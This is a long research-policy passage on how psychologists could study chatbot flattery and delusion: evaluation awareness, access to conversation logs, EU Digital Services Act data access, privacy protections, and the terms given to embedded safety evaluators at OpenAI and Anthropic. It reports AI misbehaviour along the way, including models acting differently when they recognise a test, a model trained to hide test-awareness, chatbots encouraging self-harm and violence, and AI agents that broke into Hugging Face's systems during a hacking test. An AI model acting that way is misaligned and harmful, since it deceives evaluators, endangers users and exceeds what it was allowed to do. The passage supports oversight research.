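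It is much less clear that recognising a test changes what a model does. *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026) cites experiments by Abdelnabi and Salem in which altering the internal activity associated with test awareness changed how often models complied with harmful requests. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites work in which adding or removing reasoning about being tested changed how often a model took covert actions. But the same paper also cites Knecht and colleagues, who manipulated such reasoning in open-weight models and found at most small effects on the models' answers.

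Nayan and colleagues found that the ability to recognise a test and the ability to act on that recognition vary independently, according to *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026). This may explain the mixed results, since a model can score high on EvalDetectBench without changing its behaviour. Evaluators still take seriously the possibility that models behave differently when they recognise a test. According to *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026), one outside evaluator declined to assess a leading model's alignment because the model mentioned being tested so often that the results seemed unreliable.

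A researcher can't rule out that a model noticed it was being tested just by reading its written reasoning. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* describes a model that was trained to leave out remarks about being tested, yet could still infer from a prompt, nearly as well as before, that it was in a test.

Harmful requests and covert actions are very different from flattery, so these results are weak evidence about ordinary conversation. If a model flatters less when it appears to be under test, the study would underestimate how much the product flatters its users. The factorial design offers some protection. If recognizing the test lowers flattery by the same amount in all eight conditions, subtracting one condition from another cancels the effect, and only the absolute rates are wrong.

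The model might recognise the test less often when memory is on, because a user with months of notes probably looks more real than one with an empty history. If the model flatters less when it recognises a test, flattery would then rise with memory even if the notes had no other effect. To check, the researcher could copy each finished conversation, ask the model whether it came from a test, and compare the answers with and without memory. The company can help by keeping any label that identifies a research account out of the model's input.

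### Comparison with ordinary accounts

Researchers can check for special treatment by comparing the research mode, with every layer on, against accounts that the company can't connect with them. The company would have to agree in advance that such accounts may exist, without learning which they are. The comparison could run as follows:

1. Open ordinary accounts, both free and paid, since the two may get different models.
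2. Run the same opening messages with the same simulated user through the accounts and the research mode during the same week.
3. Remove everything that identifies the route from the transcripts, including notices and formatting, and shuffle them.
4. Have graders score the conversations without knowing where they came from.
5. Compare the scores, and test whether a grader can guess the route better than chance.

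The Princeton team did some of this, but without the blind grading.

The comparison has to include enough conversations to detect a serious mismatch. If scores vary with a standard deviation of 4 flattering replies, 14 conversations on each side would leave a margin of error of about 3 replies, so a finding of "no difference" could hide a serious mismatch. To reduce the margin to 1, the researcher would need about 123 conversations on each side. Without programmatic access to the app, her assistants would have to paste nearly 2,500 messages by hand, compared with 560 in the audit. They would also have to repeat at least part of the work after major updates, because results that matched before an update might not match after it.

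If the research mode fails the comparison, the researcher can still use its switches to show that a layer can cause flattery, but she shouldn't present its rates as those of the public product. If it passes, she has good evidence against special treatment, but she still doesn't know whether the model recognised the test, because it received the same script by both routes and may have recognised it in both.

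To deal with that, she needs conversations that didn't begin as tests. Williams and colleagues at OpenAI proposed taking a real conversation, removing the last reply and having the model under study write a new one. Li and colleagues found that this doesn't remove every clue that the conversation is a test. Even when they regenerated the last nine messages, the style of the model that wrote the original still affected how test-like the transcript seemed. They recommend using conversations from the same family of models as the one under study. For ChatGPT, that means real ChatGPT conversations, and OpenAI holds by far the largest collection of those.

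## Access to records of real conversations

Besides using real conversations to disguise a test, researchers need them to find out how often a behaviour occurs in ordinary use and whom it affects. They can't learn either from experiments with simulated users.

The Princeton audit couldn't measure how many people write to ChatGPT with signs of mania or a conspiracy theory, because the researchers chose the opening messages themselves. Suppose an experiment finds that a chatbot reinforces the delusion in 30% of such conversations. That 30% could mean 300 cases in every million conversations if one conversation in 1,000 is of this kind, or three cases if one in 100,000 is.

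A user simulated by Kimi K2 also has no life outside the conversation, so it has no history of loneliness and can't lose a job afterwards. To learn whether a chatbot does more harm to lonely people, a researcher needs conversations from many real people and some information about each of them, such as their answers to a questionnaire.

Nobody can read millions of conversations, so software has to label them, and its mistakes matter most when the behaviour being studied is rare. Suppose 1,000 conversations in a million contain the behaviour, and the software catches 90% of them but wrongly flags 1% of the rest. It would flag 900 real cases and 9,990 false ones, giving an estimated rate of 1.09% when the true rate is 0.1%. A researcher can correct the estimate by reading random samples of the flagged and unflagged conversations, but only if she has access to the text.

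Researchers can get at real conversations, or at findings drawn from them, by four routes:

| Route | What it can reveal | Who selects the data | Whether others can check the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company report | Rates across the whole product | The company | They can examine the method but not the conversations |
| Joint study | Use of the product, linked to surveys or an experiment | The company and its partners | Partners can check what the company shares with them |
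| Donated chat histories | Whole conversations over months, from volunteers | The donors, then the researchers | Only if the donors allow others to see the histories |
| Access required by law | Whatever records a regulator approves | The researcher proposes and the regulator decides | Another approved researcher can ask for the same records |

### What companies publish

Anthropic's report *How People Use Claude for Support, Advice, and Companionship* (2025) starts with about 4.5 million conversations. Anthropic sorted them with software built on Claude, so that its analysts saw summaries of groups instead of individual chats. The software classed 131,484 conversations, or 2.9%, as "affective", meaning the person wanted emotional support, personal advice or company. Companionship and roleplay together accounted for less than 0.5%. Claude resisted what the user wanted in less than 10% of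 supportive conversations.

This sample is larger than any an outsider could collect, but a psychologist can't tell from it whether Claude resisted too rarely. The conversation about the sister would count as one without resistance, as would many in which Claude had nothing to resist. The share of conversations that are affective is also a poor guide to how large a part they play in people's lives. If someone had one four-hour conversation about loneliness and thirty short ones about spreadsheets, only about 3% of their conversations would be affective.

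OpenAI's 2025 analysis of ChatGPT use found that 70% of consumer use was unrelated to work. *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, which cites this figure, notes that independent evaluators have to accept such reports without verifying them. OpenAI has since begun Signals, a public data initiative with downloadable datasets and quarterly updates on how people use ChatGPT. The data are aggregated and contain no identifying details, so anyone can check a conclusion drawn from the published tables, but not how OpenAI sorted the conversations to make them.

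### Working with the company

In a joint study with a company, outside scientists can add data that its logs lack. OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab ran such a study, *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025). The team used software to search more than 3 million ChatGPT conversations for emotional cues and surveyed more than 4,000 users. In a 28-day trial, it also randomly assigned close to 1,000 people to use ChatGPT through text or one of two voice modes, and to have different kinds of conversation, and measured changes in their well-being.

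A small number of users produced a disproportionate share of the emotional cues, so an average over all users would hide the people most relevant to a study of dependence. In both the platform data and the trial, very heavy users also reported more signs of dependence. Heavy use may not be the cause. The team assigned the mode and the kind of conversation but let people decide how much to use ChatGPT, so people who were already becoming dependent may have used it more. Other scientists could repeat the trial with new volunteers but not the analysis of the 3 million conversations.

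On 8 June, OpenAI (2026) announced a more regular arrangement, the Economic Research Exchange. Each selected project gets a $25,000 grant, plus $7,500 a month for a research assistant or contractor. Projects can last up to twelve months, so the maximum is about $115,000. Researchers design and carry out the analysis, share interim findings with OpenAI's economists and coordinate publication with the company.

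The Exchange offers "approved, privacy-safe product and usage data" under a confidentiality agreement. The call for proposals rules out sharing conversation data under any circumstances. On the application form, OpenAI's *Economic Research Exchange*, researchers state how detailed the usage data need to be, what the unit of analysis is, and whether they want to link the data to outside sources. Such a link could help a psychologist compare how much people use ChatGPT with how lonely they say they are.

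However, she would have to present the project as economics. The suggested topics include labour markets, education and small businesses. Household welfare is closest to her interests, and it covers time use, decision-making and how people seek health care. Even if OpenAI accepted her proposal, she might learn from the data that the man used ChatGPT every night for a month after the family lunch, but not that ChatGPT kept blaming the will.

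### Donated chat histories

Users can give researchers their own conversations without the company's cooperation. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) analyses the chat histories of 19 people who reported, or whose families reported, that using chatbots had harmed them psychologically. The histories contained 391,562 messages in 4,761 conversations. The median conversation had 14 messages, but the mean was about 82, so some conversations must have been very long.

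The team recruited people between September 2025 and January 2026 through a survey, public announcements, word of mouth and the Human Line Project, a non-profit community for people emotionally harmed by AI. Team members, including a psychiatrist and a psychologist, read chat histories and drew up 28 codes for what users and chatbots did. A language model, Gemini 3 Flash, applied the codes to every message, using the three preceding messages as context. On a sample of 560 judgements, its codings matched the majority view of human readers 77.9% of the time.

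Users showed delusional thinking in 15.5% of their messages. Chatbots presented themselves as sentient in 21.2% of their messages and attributed grand significance to the user or the user's ideas in 37.5%. The paper gives the share of chatbot messages that were sycophantic as more than 70% in one place and more than 80% in another. Both figures need careful interpretation because the definition of sycophancy includes summarising what the user said to show understanding, which a good therapist also does.

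Two of the researchers read every message the software flagged for suicidal or violent thoughts. They confirmed 69 of the 81 messages flagged for suicidal thoughts, but only 82 of the 133 flagged for violent ones. After users expressed suicidal thoughts, chatbots discouraged self-harm or pointed to help in 56.4% of cases, and encouraged or facilitated it in 9.9%. For violent thoughts, the paper gives two different figures for how often chatbots encouraged violence, 17% and 33%. The higher figure is probably right, since it appears twice and the paper elsewhere gives 16.7% as the share of replies that discouraged violence.

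Conversations continued for more than twice as long after a message expressing romantic interest as after other messages. Moore and colleagues suggest that these messages may keep people engaged, but acknowledge that engagement may also lead to the messages. Simulated users can't settle this because they follow instructions to continue. An experiment with real users could, but few ethics committees would let a chatbot express romantic interest in vulnerable people to measure how long they keep talking.

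None of these percentages applies to ChatGPT users in general, because the donors had already suffered harm and the researchers kept only histories that showed signs of delusion. The researchers also had no histories from similar people who came to no harm, so they can't tell which of the chatbots' habits contributed. Chatbots may well flatter everyone this much, for example. Only four donors gave their age or sex, so the study is little help in identifying who is most at risk. The team also couldn't determine which model had replied to nine of the 19 donors.

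Moore and colleagues published their codes, software and labels but not the full conversation histories. Another team can apply the codes to newly donated conversations, or to a company's logs if the company agrees, but can't read the original conversations to check the labels. This matters more for some codes than others. For example, Gemini's labels for when a chatbot had misrepresented its abilities matched the human readers' labels little more often than expected by chance.

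### Article 40 of the Digital Services Act

The European Union's Digital Services Act, or DSA, regulates online platforms and search engines. Those with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU have extra duties once the European Commission designates them as "very large". Article 40, which Prighter's *Due Diligence obligations for a transparent and safe online environment* reproduces in full, requires designated services to give approved researchers access to data that the public can't see. The procedure works as follows:

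1. The researcher plans a project on a "systemic risk" in the EU or on what the company does to reduce one. The risks include harm to minors, to public health and to people's physical and mental well-being, so a study of delusion or dependence could qualify.
2. She applies through an online portal. She has to belong to a research organisation, be independent of commercial interests, disclose her funding and be able to protect the data. She also has to justify her need for the data and promise to publish the results free of charge.
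3. Her application goes to the regulator in her own EU country or in the one where the company is established. The second of these makes the decision in either case.
4. Within 80 working days, that regulator either sends the company a request for the data or explains to her why it won't. It can take longer if it gives reasons. The request specifies how she will see the data.
5. The company has 15 days to ask for changes, on either of two grounds. It can object that it doesn't have the data, or that access would seriously endanger the security of its service or confidential information such as trade secrets. It has to suggest an alternative, and the regulator decides within another 15 days.
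6. The company provides access, and she carries out the study and publishes it.

According to the European Centre for Algorithmic Transparency's *FAQs* (2025), researchers have been able to apply for data access since 29 October 2025. The company can ask for mediation, but the outcome doesn't bind the regulator. The company's commercial interests may justify stricter conditions but don't automatically justify refusal. The regulator also publishes an overview of each request, which would help other researchers check the study.

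ChatGPT is now covered, but researchers can't use the procedure for it yet. The European Commission announced on 31 August 2026 that it had designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine, which must meet the additional duties by January 2027 (*Commission Designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox Under Digital Services Act*). Hajdari (2026), in *EU places ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox under strictest digital safety rules*, describes it as the first AI chatbot to be designated. Ireland's media regulator will decide on applications. If a researcher applied in the first week of January and the regulator took its full 80 working days, she would have an answer in late April or early May.

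It is less clear whether she could ask about ordinary conversations. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, explain that the designation depends on ChatGPT's web search, which 159.1 million people in the EU use. The man's conversation about his sister may never have involved a search. The Commission calls ChatGPT a "hybrid service", and its decision doesn't appear to separate search from chat. Vermeulen and Lemoine think there is a case for treating the chat function as a "related system" whose risks OpenAI has to assess. If regulators disagree, the law could give a psychologist access to records of people looking up news and health advice, but not to the long personal exchanges she wants to study.

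Other chatbots can come under the law through the services that contain them. An earlier report, Agence Europe's *ChatGPT could soon be designated as a Very Large Online Platform*, gives the Commission's view that large AI models could be covered if a designated service had integrated them. The Irish Times' *ChatGPT faces tougher rules under EU online safety regime* (2026) reports that the DSA was already being used to investigate Grok, the chatbot on the social network X. Vermeulen and Lemoine report that the campaign group AlgorithmWatch is using its approved access to study the AI summaries in Google's search results. Claude has no designation of its own, so a psychologist can't use Article 40 to request Anthropic's conversation logs.

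If regulators accept the chat function, researchers may be able to request more than transcripts. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/2050* (2025) lists examples of data they can request, including users' individual histories, the results of tests that companies run before launching a feature, and records of changes to moderation systems. These examples mostly suit social media, but the regulation allows for others. A psychologist could try asking when OpenAI changed what triggers its safety router and what the company's tests found. Companies are also supposed to publish catalogues of available data, particularly data on risks they have identified. Scott and Jahangir note in *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports* (2026) that Google has added users' unhealthy relationships with chatbots to its list of risks, which should make it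 harder to dismiss a request on that subject.

Article 40 gives researchers access to records but no right to run experiments. A psychologist could learn from the records that the router had diverted the message at turn 8, but couldn't require OpenAI to resend the message with the router off. Only regulators can require a company to explain how its algorithms work and how it tests them.

A separate rule lets researchers without a university post obtain data that anyone can see on a service's website or app. This is useful for studying public posts, but chatbot conversations are normally private. Companies haven't always complied even with this easier duty. By October 2025, the Commission had reached preliminary findings against X, Meta and TikTok over researchers' access to public data. A psychologist would therefore be unwise to plan a doctorate that depends on getting ChatGPT's private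 records on time.

### The privacy of people in the conversations

A record of a long conversation with a chatbot can contain things the user has told nobody else. It can also contain private information about other people. For example, a man asking about his sister might reveal her feelings as he understands them, perhaps her telephone number, and details of their mother's will. He might agree to share the record with a university, but nobody has asked his sister, who never used the chatbot and doesn't know the conversation exists.

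Removing names would not protect her much. A cousin who read the record would recognize her from the changed number, the missed family lunch and the letter she received ending contact. In 2006, the internet company AOL published the searches of about 650,000 users, with numbers in place of their names. Reporters at *The New York Times* soon identified one of them, a 62-year-old widow in Georgia, from her searches. A chatbot history usually contains much more than a list of searches. An editor could alter the identifying details, but here the changed number is also the evidence that the chatbot was wrong.

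To protect participants' privacy, Moore and colleagues removed identifiers before the analysis and withheld the full conversation histories. But their paper describes individual cases and quotes messages word for word. Some participants had already appeared in the news, so a reader who remembered the stories might recognise them. One participant had died by suicide and so could not approve or withdraw any quotation.

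**Secure analysis rooms** reduce the risk of leaked copies by giving the researcher a computer system on which she can analyse the records but not download them. The EU's rules allow regulators to require this, and either the company or a third party can run the system. A third party would be better for a study critical of the company, which could otherwise watch the analysis in progress. Moore and colleagues want companies to put anonymised reports of harm into secure repositories, along with borderline cases in which nobody came to harm. Those cases would provide the comparison that their own study lacked. The researcher can still read about the sister, though, and somebody still has to check the quotations and figures that leave the room.

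With **aggregate queries**, nobody outside the company reads the conversations. The researcher sends in her codes, the company's computers apply them to the logs, and she receives only totals. Moore and colleagues' software could probably work this way. Totals can still expose people. Suppose one query finds 12 users in a village who discussed suicide, and a second, which leaves out women over 70, finds 11. Anyone who knows the only woman over 70 in the village who uses the chatbot can then work out that she discussed suicide.

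The company can guard against this by adding random noise to each total. In differential privacy, a standard method, the noise in a count of people has a standard deviation of about 1.4 divided by ε, which the company sets lower for stronger protection. If ε is 0.1, the standard deviation is 14, which hardly affects a count of 20,000 people but would make a count of 19 useless. The number of people with severe delusions in a small group may be about that low. Each further query also weakens the protection unless the company adds more noise.

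Aggregate queries also limit discovery, because a researcher has to know what she is looking for before she can ask the company to count it. Moore and colleagues found their codes by reading. They also had to read the flagged messages to learn that 51 of the 133 supposedly violent ones were not violent. A sensible arrangement would use aggregate queries for the counts and let a few approved people read a small random sample in a secure room to check the labels.

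Asking for **consent** respects users' wishes but makes it harder to measure how common a behaviour is. Suppose a company invites 10,000 randomly chosen users to share their histories, 2,000 agree, and 40 of those histories show the behaviour. The rate among volunteers is 2%. If none of the 8,000 who refused had experienced the behaviour, the rate for everyone invited would be 0.4%. If all of them had, it would be 80.4%. The company could narrow the range by running the same software over the refusers' logs and releasing only a total, much as it already does for its own reports. Some refusers would object to that too, and the company ought to mention this analysis in the invitation.

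The user can't consent for his sister, and asking for her consent would reveal what he said about her. Researchers could leave out every conversation about another person, but they would then lose most of the material on quarrels, jealousy and loneliness. It seems more reasonable to remove names, let a few people read such conversations under a duty of confidentiality, and forbid them to publish her story or quote the messages about her. She would still lose some privacy, but the company already holds the conversation, and a few more readers bound by those rules would expose her much less than publishing the log would.

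## Who is let in, and on what terms

Outside the EU's procedure for platform records, the company that runs a chatbot usually chooses the few researchers who may read its users' conversations. It also decides who gets logs, switches and old versions of the model. A psychologist who has all of these could still lose her study if the company refuses to renew her access, closes her account because her test messages look like misuse, or cuts from her paper the details another laboratory would need to repeat the work.

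A company that selects which studies get access can distort what a field finds even if every researcher is honest. Imagine 100 proposals to study flattery, of which 50 would find something embarrassing and 50 would not. If the company accepts 8 from the first group and 24 from the second, a quarter of the published studies will report a problem instead of half. The company can produce this bias without foreseeing any particular result, just by preferring topics on which bad news is less likely.

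### How companies choose researchers

In 2024, Harrington and Vermeulen found that companies controlled most access programmes and could favour research that suited their own priorities or threatened them less commercially. The evidence that they did so is mostly circumstantial. Inflection, which made the chatbot Pi, brought in outside testers for bioengineering because it considered that field high-risk. OpenAI acknowledged that its choice of outside testers for GPT-4 had favoured English-speaking academics in the US, Canada and the UK, and it later recruited more widely. Another team, whose work Harrington and Vermeulen cite, had a strong impression that access to OpenAI employees helped people get into its programmes. None of this shows that a company rejected a project because it feared the result, and an outsider would have to see the rejected applications to find out.

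OpenAI's Researcher Access Program subsidises use of the API for research on responsible deployment and the risks of AI. The *Researcher Access Program Application*, as it stood in March 2025, invited early-stage researchers from every country where the API was available, especially those with little money. Applicants had to submit their research questions, design, timetable and budget. OpenAI contacted only those it selected, so applicants who heard nothing couldn't tell whether OpenAI disliked their research question, had run out of credits or hadn't yet read their application.

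Anthropic's External Researcher Access Program has worked in much the same way, offering free API credits for the company's standard models. It supports research on AI safety and alignment (whether a model does what people intend). A study of flattery fits that scope well enough, but a sociologist studying how chatbots affect family quarrels might have to stretch her description of the project to fit.

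ChatGPT for Academic Researchers, the programme of free subscriptions, is much larger. OpenAI's *Accelerating scientific discovery with ChatGPT for Academic Researchers* describes a first group of 10,000 people, growing to 100,000 through 2027. Applicants must belong to a selected university or college with a high level of research activity, prove their affiliation and describe their intended scientific use. These rules exclude a clinician at an ordinary hospital and a psychologist at a small teaching college. Axios noted that the programme isn't aimed at people who study AI itself, although OpenAI writes that its strategy is "not to decide which scientific problems deserve attention".

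A psychologist who did get in would benefit from OpenAI's default of not training on participants' data. Her test conversations would be less likely to end up in the next model's training data and spoil a later comparison. But participants also get higher usage limits and larger context windows than ordinary users. If she studied how a chatbot loses track of a long conversation, the version she tested might keep track of more than the one her patients use.

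OpenAI doesn't mention lifting any safeguards in either of its programmes, but it does lift them for some contracted evaluators. For an evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol in June, METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models, received the final model, a "railfree" version and the model's unedited written reasoning. METR worked under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve its post. Academics with free credits get much less access but don't need OpenAI's approval to publish their papers.

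### Bans and lawsuits

Studying delusion can involve sending hundreds of alarming messages like those in the Princeton audit. Software that looks for misuse or for users in danger can't easily distinguish these messages from genuine ones. If the company closes the account partway through a study, the researcher may lose the memory and history she was studying.

A safe harbour is a promise not to ban or sue researchers who test a system in good faith under stated rules. In March 2024, more than 350 researchers and advocates signed an open letter asking AI companies for one. Researchers who look for flaws in ordinary software already had similar promises from many companies, as well as legal safeguards from the US Department of Justice. Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (2025), a policy brief on the proposal behind the letter, reports that none of the seven leading developers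 reviewed offered comprehensive protection. The companies' terms prohibited jailbreaking, which means wording a request to get around a model's safeguards, even when the purpose was to assess a danger.

The proposal covered account closures as well as lawsuits. For closures, Harrington and Vermeulen describe a process in which a researcher registers her identity and plan in advance. If the company's software then flags her account, staff compare her messages with the plan and restore the account if they match. Harrington and Vermeulen add that companies should give reasons for closing an account, let independent reviewers hear appeals, and guarantee an answer within a set time.

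Registration makes research on conversation harder because the company learns which accounts belong to researchers, and the best check on a research mode uses accounts that the company can't identify. A third party could hold the register and disclose an entry only after the company had flagged that account, so researchers would stay anonymous unless they needed protection.

US authorities have adopted little of this. In October 2024 the US Copyright Office recommended against an exemption that would have let researchers get around technical protections to study generative AI. It reasoned that the researchers' difficulties came from companies' control over their own platforms, which a copyright exemption wouldn't change. Six AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence in September 2026. The accord commits them to independent evaluation but, according to Reuters, doesn't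 specify how evaluators should conduct it. That month, evaluators were still asking for protection from retaliation in a public letter with more than 200 signatures.

### The European code of practice

The European Union has gone further with its voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025. The code largely lets companies decide how much access is appropriate, but those that sign its safety chapter agree to give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to the most capable model they have released, to its written reasoning, and to the version with the fewest safeguards. They also agree to publish their criteria for choosing evaluators and not to train on the evaluators' tests without permission.

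The code also includes a safe harbour. A company may not retaliate, by legal or technical means, against evaluators who respect limits such as not disrupting the service or misusing users' data. It can normally delay publication by no more than 30 working days. This is close to the protection requested in the 2024 letter, but it covers only evaluators whom the company has admitted. A psychologist who tests ChatGPT from her own account without applying to anyone can't rely on it.

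The code may also exclude her because the access it provides is for assessing "systemic risks". OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote partly to meet the code, lists these as cybersecurity, harmful manipulation, loss of control, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. A study of how a chatbot talks people into false beliefs might count as research on manipulation, but a study of why lonely people come to depend on one would be harder to fit into these categories. The code provides access to versions of a model, so she would still lack access to the router and the memory.

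NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* reports that the EU's AI Act, the law behind the code, recommends outside evaluators for large developers but doesn't require them either.

### Who controls the findings

The most detailed evidence on publication comes from embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside a company with some of its internal systems. Interest in these evaluators grew after July 2026, when OpenAI's AI agents, during a test of their hacking skills, broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that they should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". OpenAI agreed a few days later that embedded evaluators should have editorial independence.

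Two people told Reuters that as late as 5 October Anthropic and OpenAI were negotiating for strict control over what evaluators could publish, because they feared that trade secrets would reach rivals. One of them said the companies had discussed having employees watch the evaluators work. According to one person, Anthropic had softened its position by 8 October. All of these sources were anonymous, and both companies disputed their account. Anthropic said that evaluators it already knew controlled their own methods and conclusions and decided what to publish, but that it kept the right to approve reports by new ones. OpenAI said it sought only the removal of confidential information, not approval of whole reports, and that evaluators could disclose major redactions.

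Reuters described three tiers of access that Anthropic announced on 15 October. Evaluators in the first tier carry out narrow investigations and need approval to publish. Those in the second see more and can publish without approval. Anthropic can require them to make redactions, but they may challenge these in public. Those in the third also get access like an employee's, with similar rights to publish. METR is in the third tier. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is in the first and may move up.

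Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company can't publish everything relevant to its safety work, because some of it would help malicious actors or competitors. Evaluators are supposed to see that material and tell the public what they conclude from it. This arrangement suits an audit better than a scientific paper, which other people have to be able to check.

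From August to October, METR staff assessed how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. According to uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, a German repost of the report, METR could publish its overall conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted much of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR concluded that the public would have to rely on METR's judgement far more than was ideal. For that review, Anthropic could redact anything not already public, which is broader than the "narrowly defined" redactions it announced in October.

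Redactions don't always do this much damage. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), on a pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, states that nothing important to its conclusions was missing except where the report said so. The difference probably comes from the subject, since measurements of how fast a company's research is going are much more valuable to its competitors than a count of flattering replies. A psychologist might therefore keep most of her evidence, but would probably have to fight to include the router's triggers or the text of a system prompt.

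Evaluators may also censor themselves, which no contract clause about editorial control would prevent. METR and Redwood Research, another nonprofit, investigated the Hugging Face incident at OpenAI over three visits, which took six days instead of the planned two. They stood by their findings and praised the access they eventually got. But according to Reuters, they also said that considering the risk of deterring companies from inviting evaluators in future had influenced how they wrote and redacted the report.

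*OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) describes OpenAI's principles for assessors, which include time to fix a problem before publication. This delay is sensible for a security flaw that others could exploit, but in psychology it can make a correct finding impossible to confirm, because the company may release the fixed version before the paper is published. Other researchers would then need the company to keep the old version available to them.

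### OpenAI's agreements with four evaluators

On 16 November, OpenAI announced its first embedded assessments, with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* summarises their tasks. Apollo will examine whether models could work covertly against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice. METR will look for misbehaviour in the company's largest run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results. Transluce will review OpenAI's own tests of its models' behaviour, and Goodfire will study what happens inside models during training.

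Apollo and Transluce have described their terms in some detail. They differ from Anthropic's, and from each other:

| Evaluator | Access | Publication |
|---|---|---|
| SecureBio at Anthropic | The chapter of one risk report that deals with chemical and biological weapons | Needs Anthropic's approval |
| METR at Anthropic | Six people, with roughly the access of Anthropic's own risk assessors | Needs no approval; Anthropic can require narrow redactions |
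| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Six people for four months, with selected models, training data and records | Two reports; OpenAI can request redactions, though not merely because a finding is unfavourable |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks with a handful of models and selected internal tests | Controls its report, subject to redactions; can't publish results on models used only inside OpenAI |

Apollo's terms also restrict what it can publish from conversations with OpenAI staff. According to the terms quoted in thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Apollo can't publish something an employee has told it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo can say so. A psychologist working under these terms might learn from an engineer why a change to the system prompt had made the chatbot warmer, but she could publish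 the explanation only if the company confirmed it or she showed it by experiment.

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* openly describes the limits on its access. OpenAI must approve the staff Transluce sends and decides on any request for more access. Transluce writes that its access isn't comparable to an employee's. In return, it will report what it asked for and what OpenAI refused. Transluce takes no payment, and its unredacted findings go to a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Publishing the refusals is a useful condition that any researcher could ask for, because it shows readers where the company kept a study from going further.

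Critics compared the agreements with the "employee-like access" that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised evaluators in September. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, objected that the scopes were very narrow, that only two of the evaluators seemed able to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that embedded evaluation has no standards yet, that it expects to deepen the relationships, and that evaluators can ask to speak to employees who aren't on the approved list.

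Mother Jones, whose parent organisation is suing OpenAI over copyright, argued that a truly independent investigation wouldn't let the company dictate different terms to each assessor. Different tasks need different access, so variation alone proves little. It is more telling that METR's assignment was narrower than the one it had proposed, as OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote.

Criticism continued after the announcement. In late November, thezvi reported that three safety researchers recently dismissed by OpenAI saw the agreements as a retreat from Altman's promise. One of them, Mikita Balesni, recalled watching auditors negotiate for small improvements in access that he thought Altman had already promised. According to thezvi, OpenAI said it dismissed the three for improperly sharing information in an outside safety collaboration. Whether or not the dismissals were justified, they may make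 other employees more careful about what they tell evaluators. The three researchers have reason to be critical of OpenAI, but the terms published by Apollo and Transluce support much of what the researchers said about access.

### Dependence on the company

An evaluator that expects to need access next year has a reason to stay on good terms with the company that grants it. METR takes no payment from AI companies for its evaluations, but it gets free access to their products and unreleased models. NPR quotes it acknowledging that this gives it an incentive to keep the relationship "cordial". Accenture, Anthropic's first embedded evaluator, has a separate business promoting Anthropic's products to other companies, which neither announcement of the partnership mentioned.

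The pressure also affects how much work evaluators can do. SecureBio agreed to test OpenAI's Astra model in five working days and got four. According to a standard that several evaluators have adopted, at least 20 are often necessary. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told NPR that the companies have "all the bargaining power" and that only a legal requirement would change this.

University researchers can still depend on the companies they study, even though their salaries don't come from evaluations. A doctoral student whose thesis relies on a company's research mode could lose three or four years of work if the company withdrew it, and she can't get ChatGPT from another supplier. She is probably easier to discourage than METR, which can complain publicly and expect newspapers to notice. Guaranteed access until the end of a study, whatever the early results show, would help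 her more than a general promise of independence.

### Researchers without a contract

Psychologists and sociologists who have no agreement with the companies get very little of the access that those companies granted in the autumn of 2026. The four assessments at OpenAI mainly concern models that might deceive their developers or escape their control. Transluce's assessment comes closest to what these researchers study, because it will check how well OpenAI's tests detect deception and manipulation. METR's access at Anthropic excludes customer data, so even the outsiders with the deepest access there can't read the conversations that these researchers most want to study.

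An independent scientist can use the public app, pay for the API or apply for credits, and in Europe she may soon be able to request records from ChatGPT. Researchers have done some of the best work on long conversations with no more access than this. The Princeton team pasted its messages into the app, and Moore and colleagues asked users for their chat histories. No company could edit either paper. If the Princeton team had signed a contract for router logs, it might have learned why GPT-4o behaved better in the app, but OpenAI might have claimed the explanation as confidential.

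A psychologist should therefore be cautious about giving up her freedom to publish for a little more access. Free credits with no conditions are worth having. A log of which model wrote each reply might justify a short delay before publication, but probably not giving the company a right to approve the paper. Sociologists will often have less reason to accept such restrictions, because they want to know how chatbot use differs between groups of people, and none of these programmes offers data on users.

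### An independent body to allocate access

In a 2024 report supported by Mozilla, Harrington and Vermeulen proposed that policymakers create an access programme for researchers, with a body outside the companies judging applications. For subsidised API access, they suggest using reviewers at public institutions, such as the US National Science Foundation's programme for sharing AI resources or a government AI safety institute. In the EU, a regulator already decides who gets access to platform records. The proposal would extend this principle of independent review to AI models.

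A psychologist would benefit because she could openly describe her project as a study of dependence, have it judged by qualified reviewers, and get reasons if they refused it. The body could also publish its acceptance rates for critical and uncritical proposals, keep the register of research accounts, and settle disputes over redactions as a third party.

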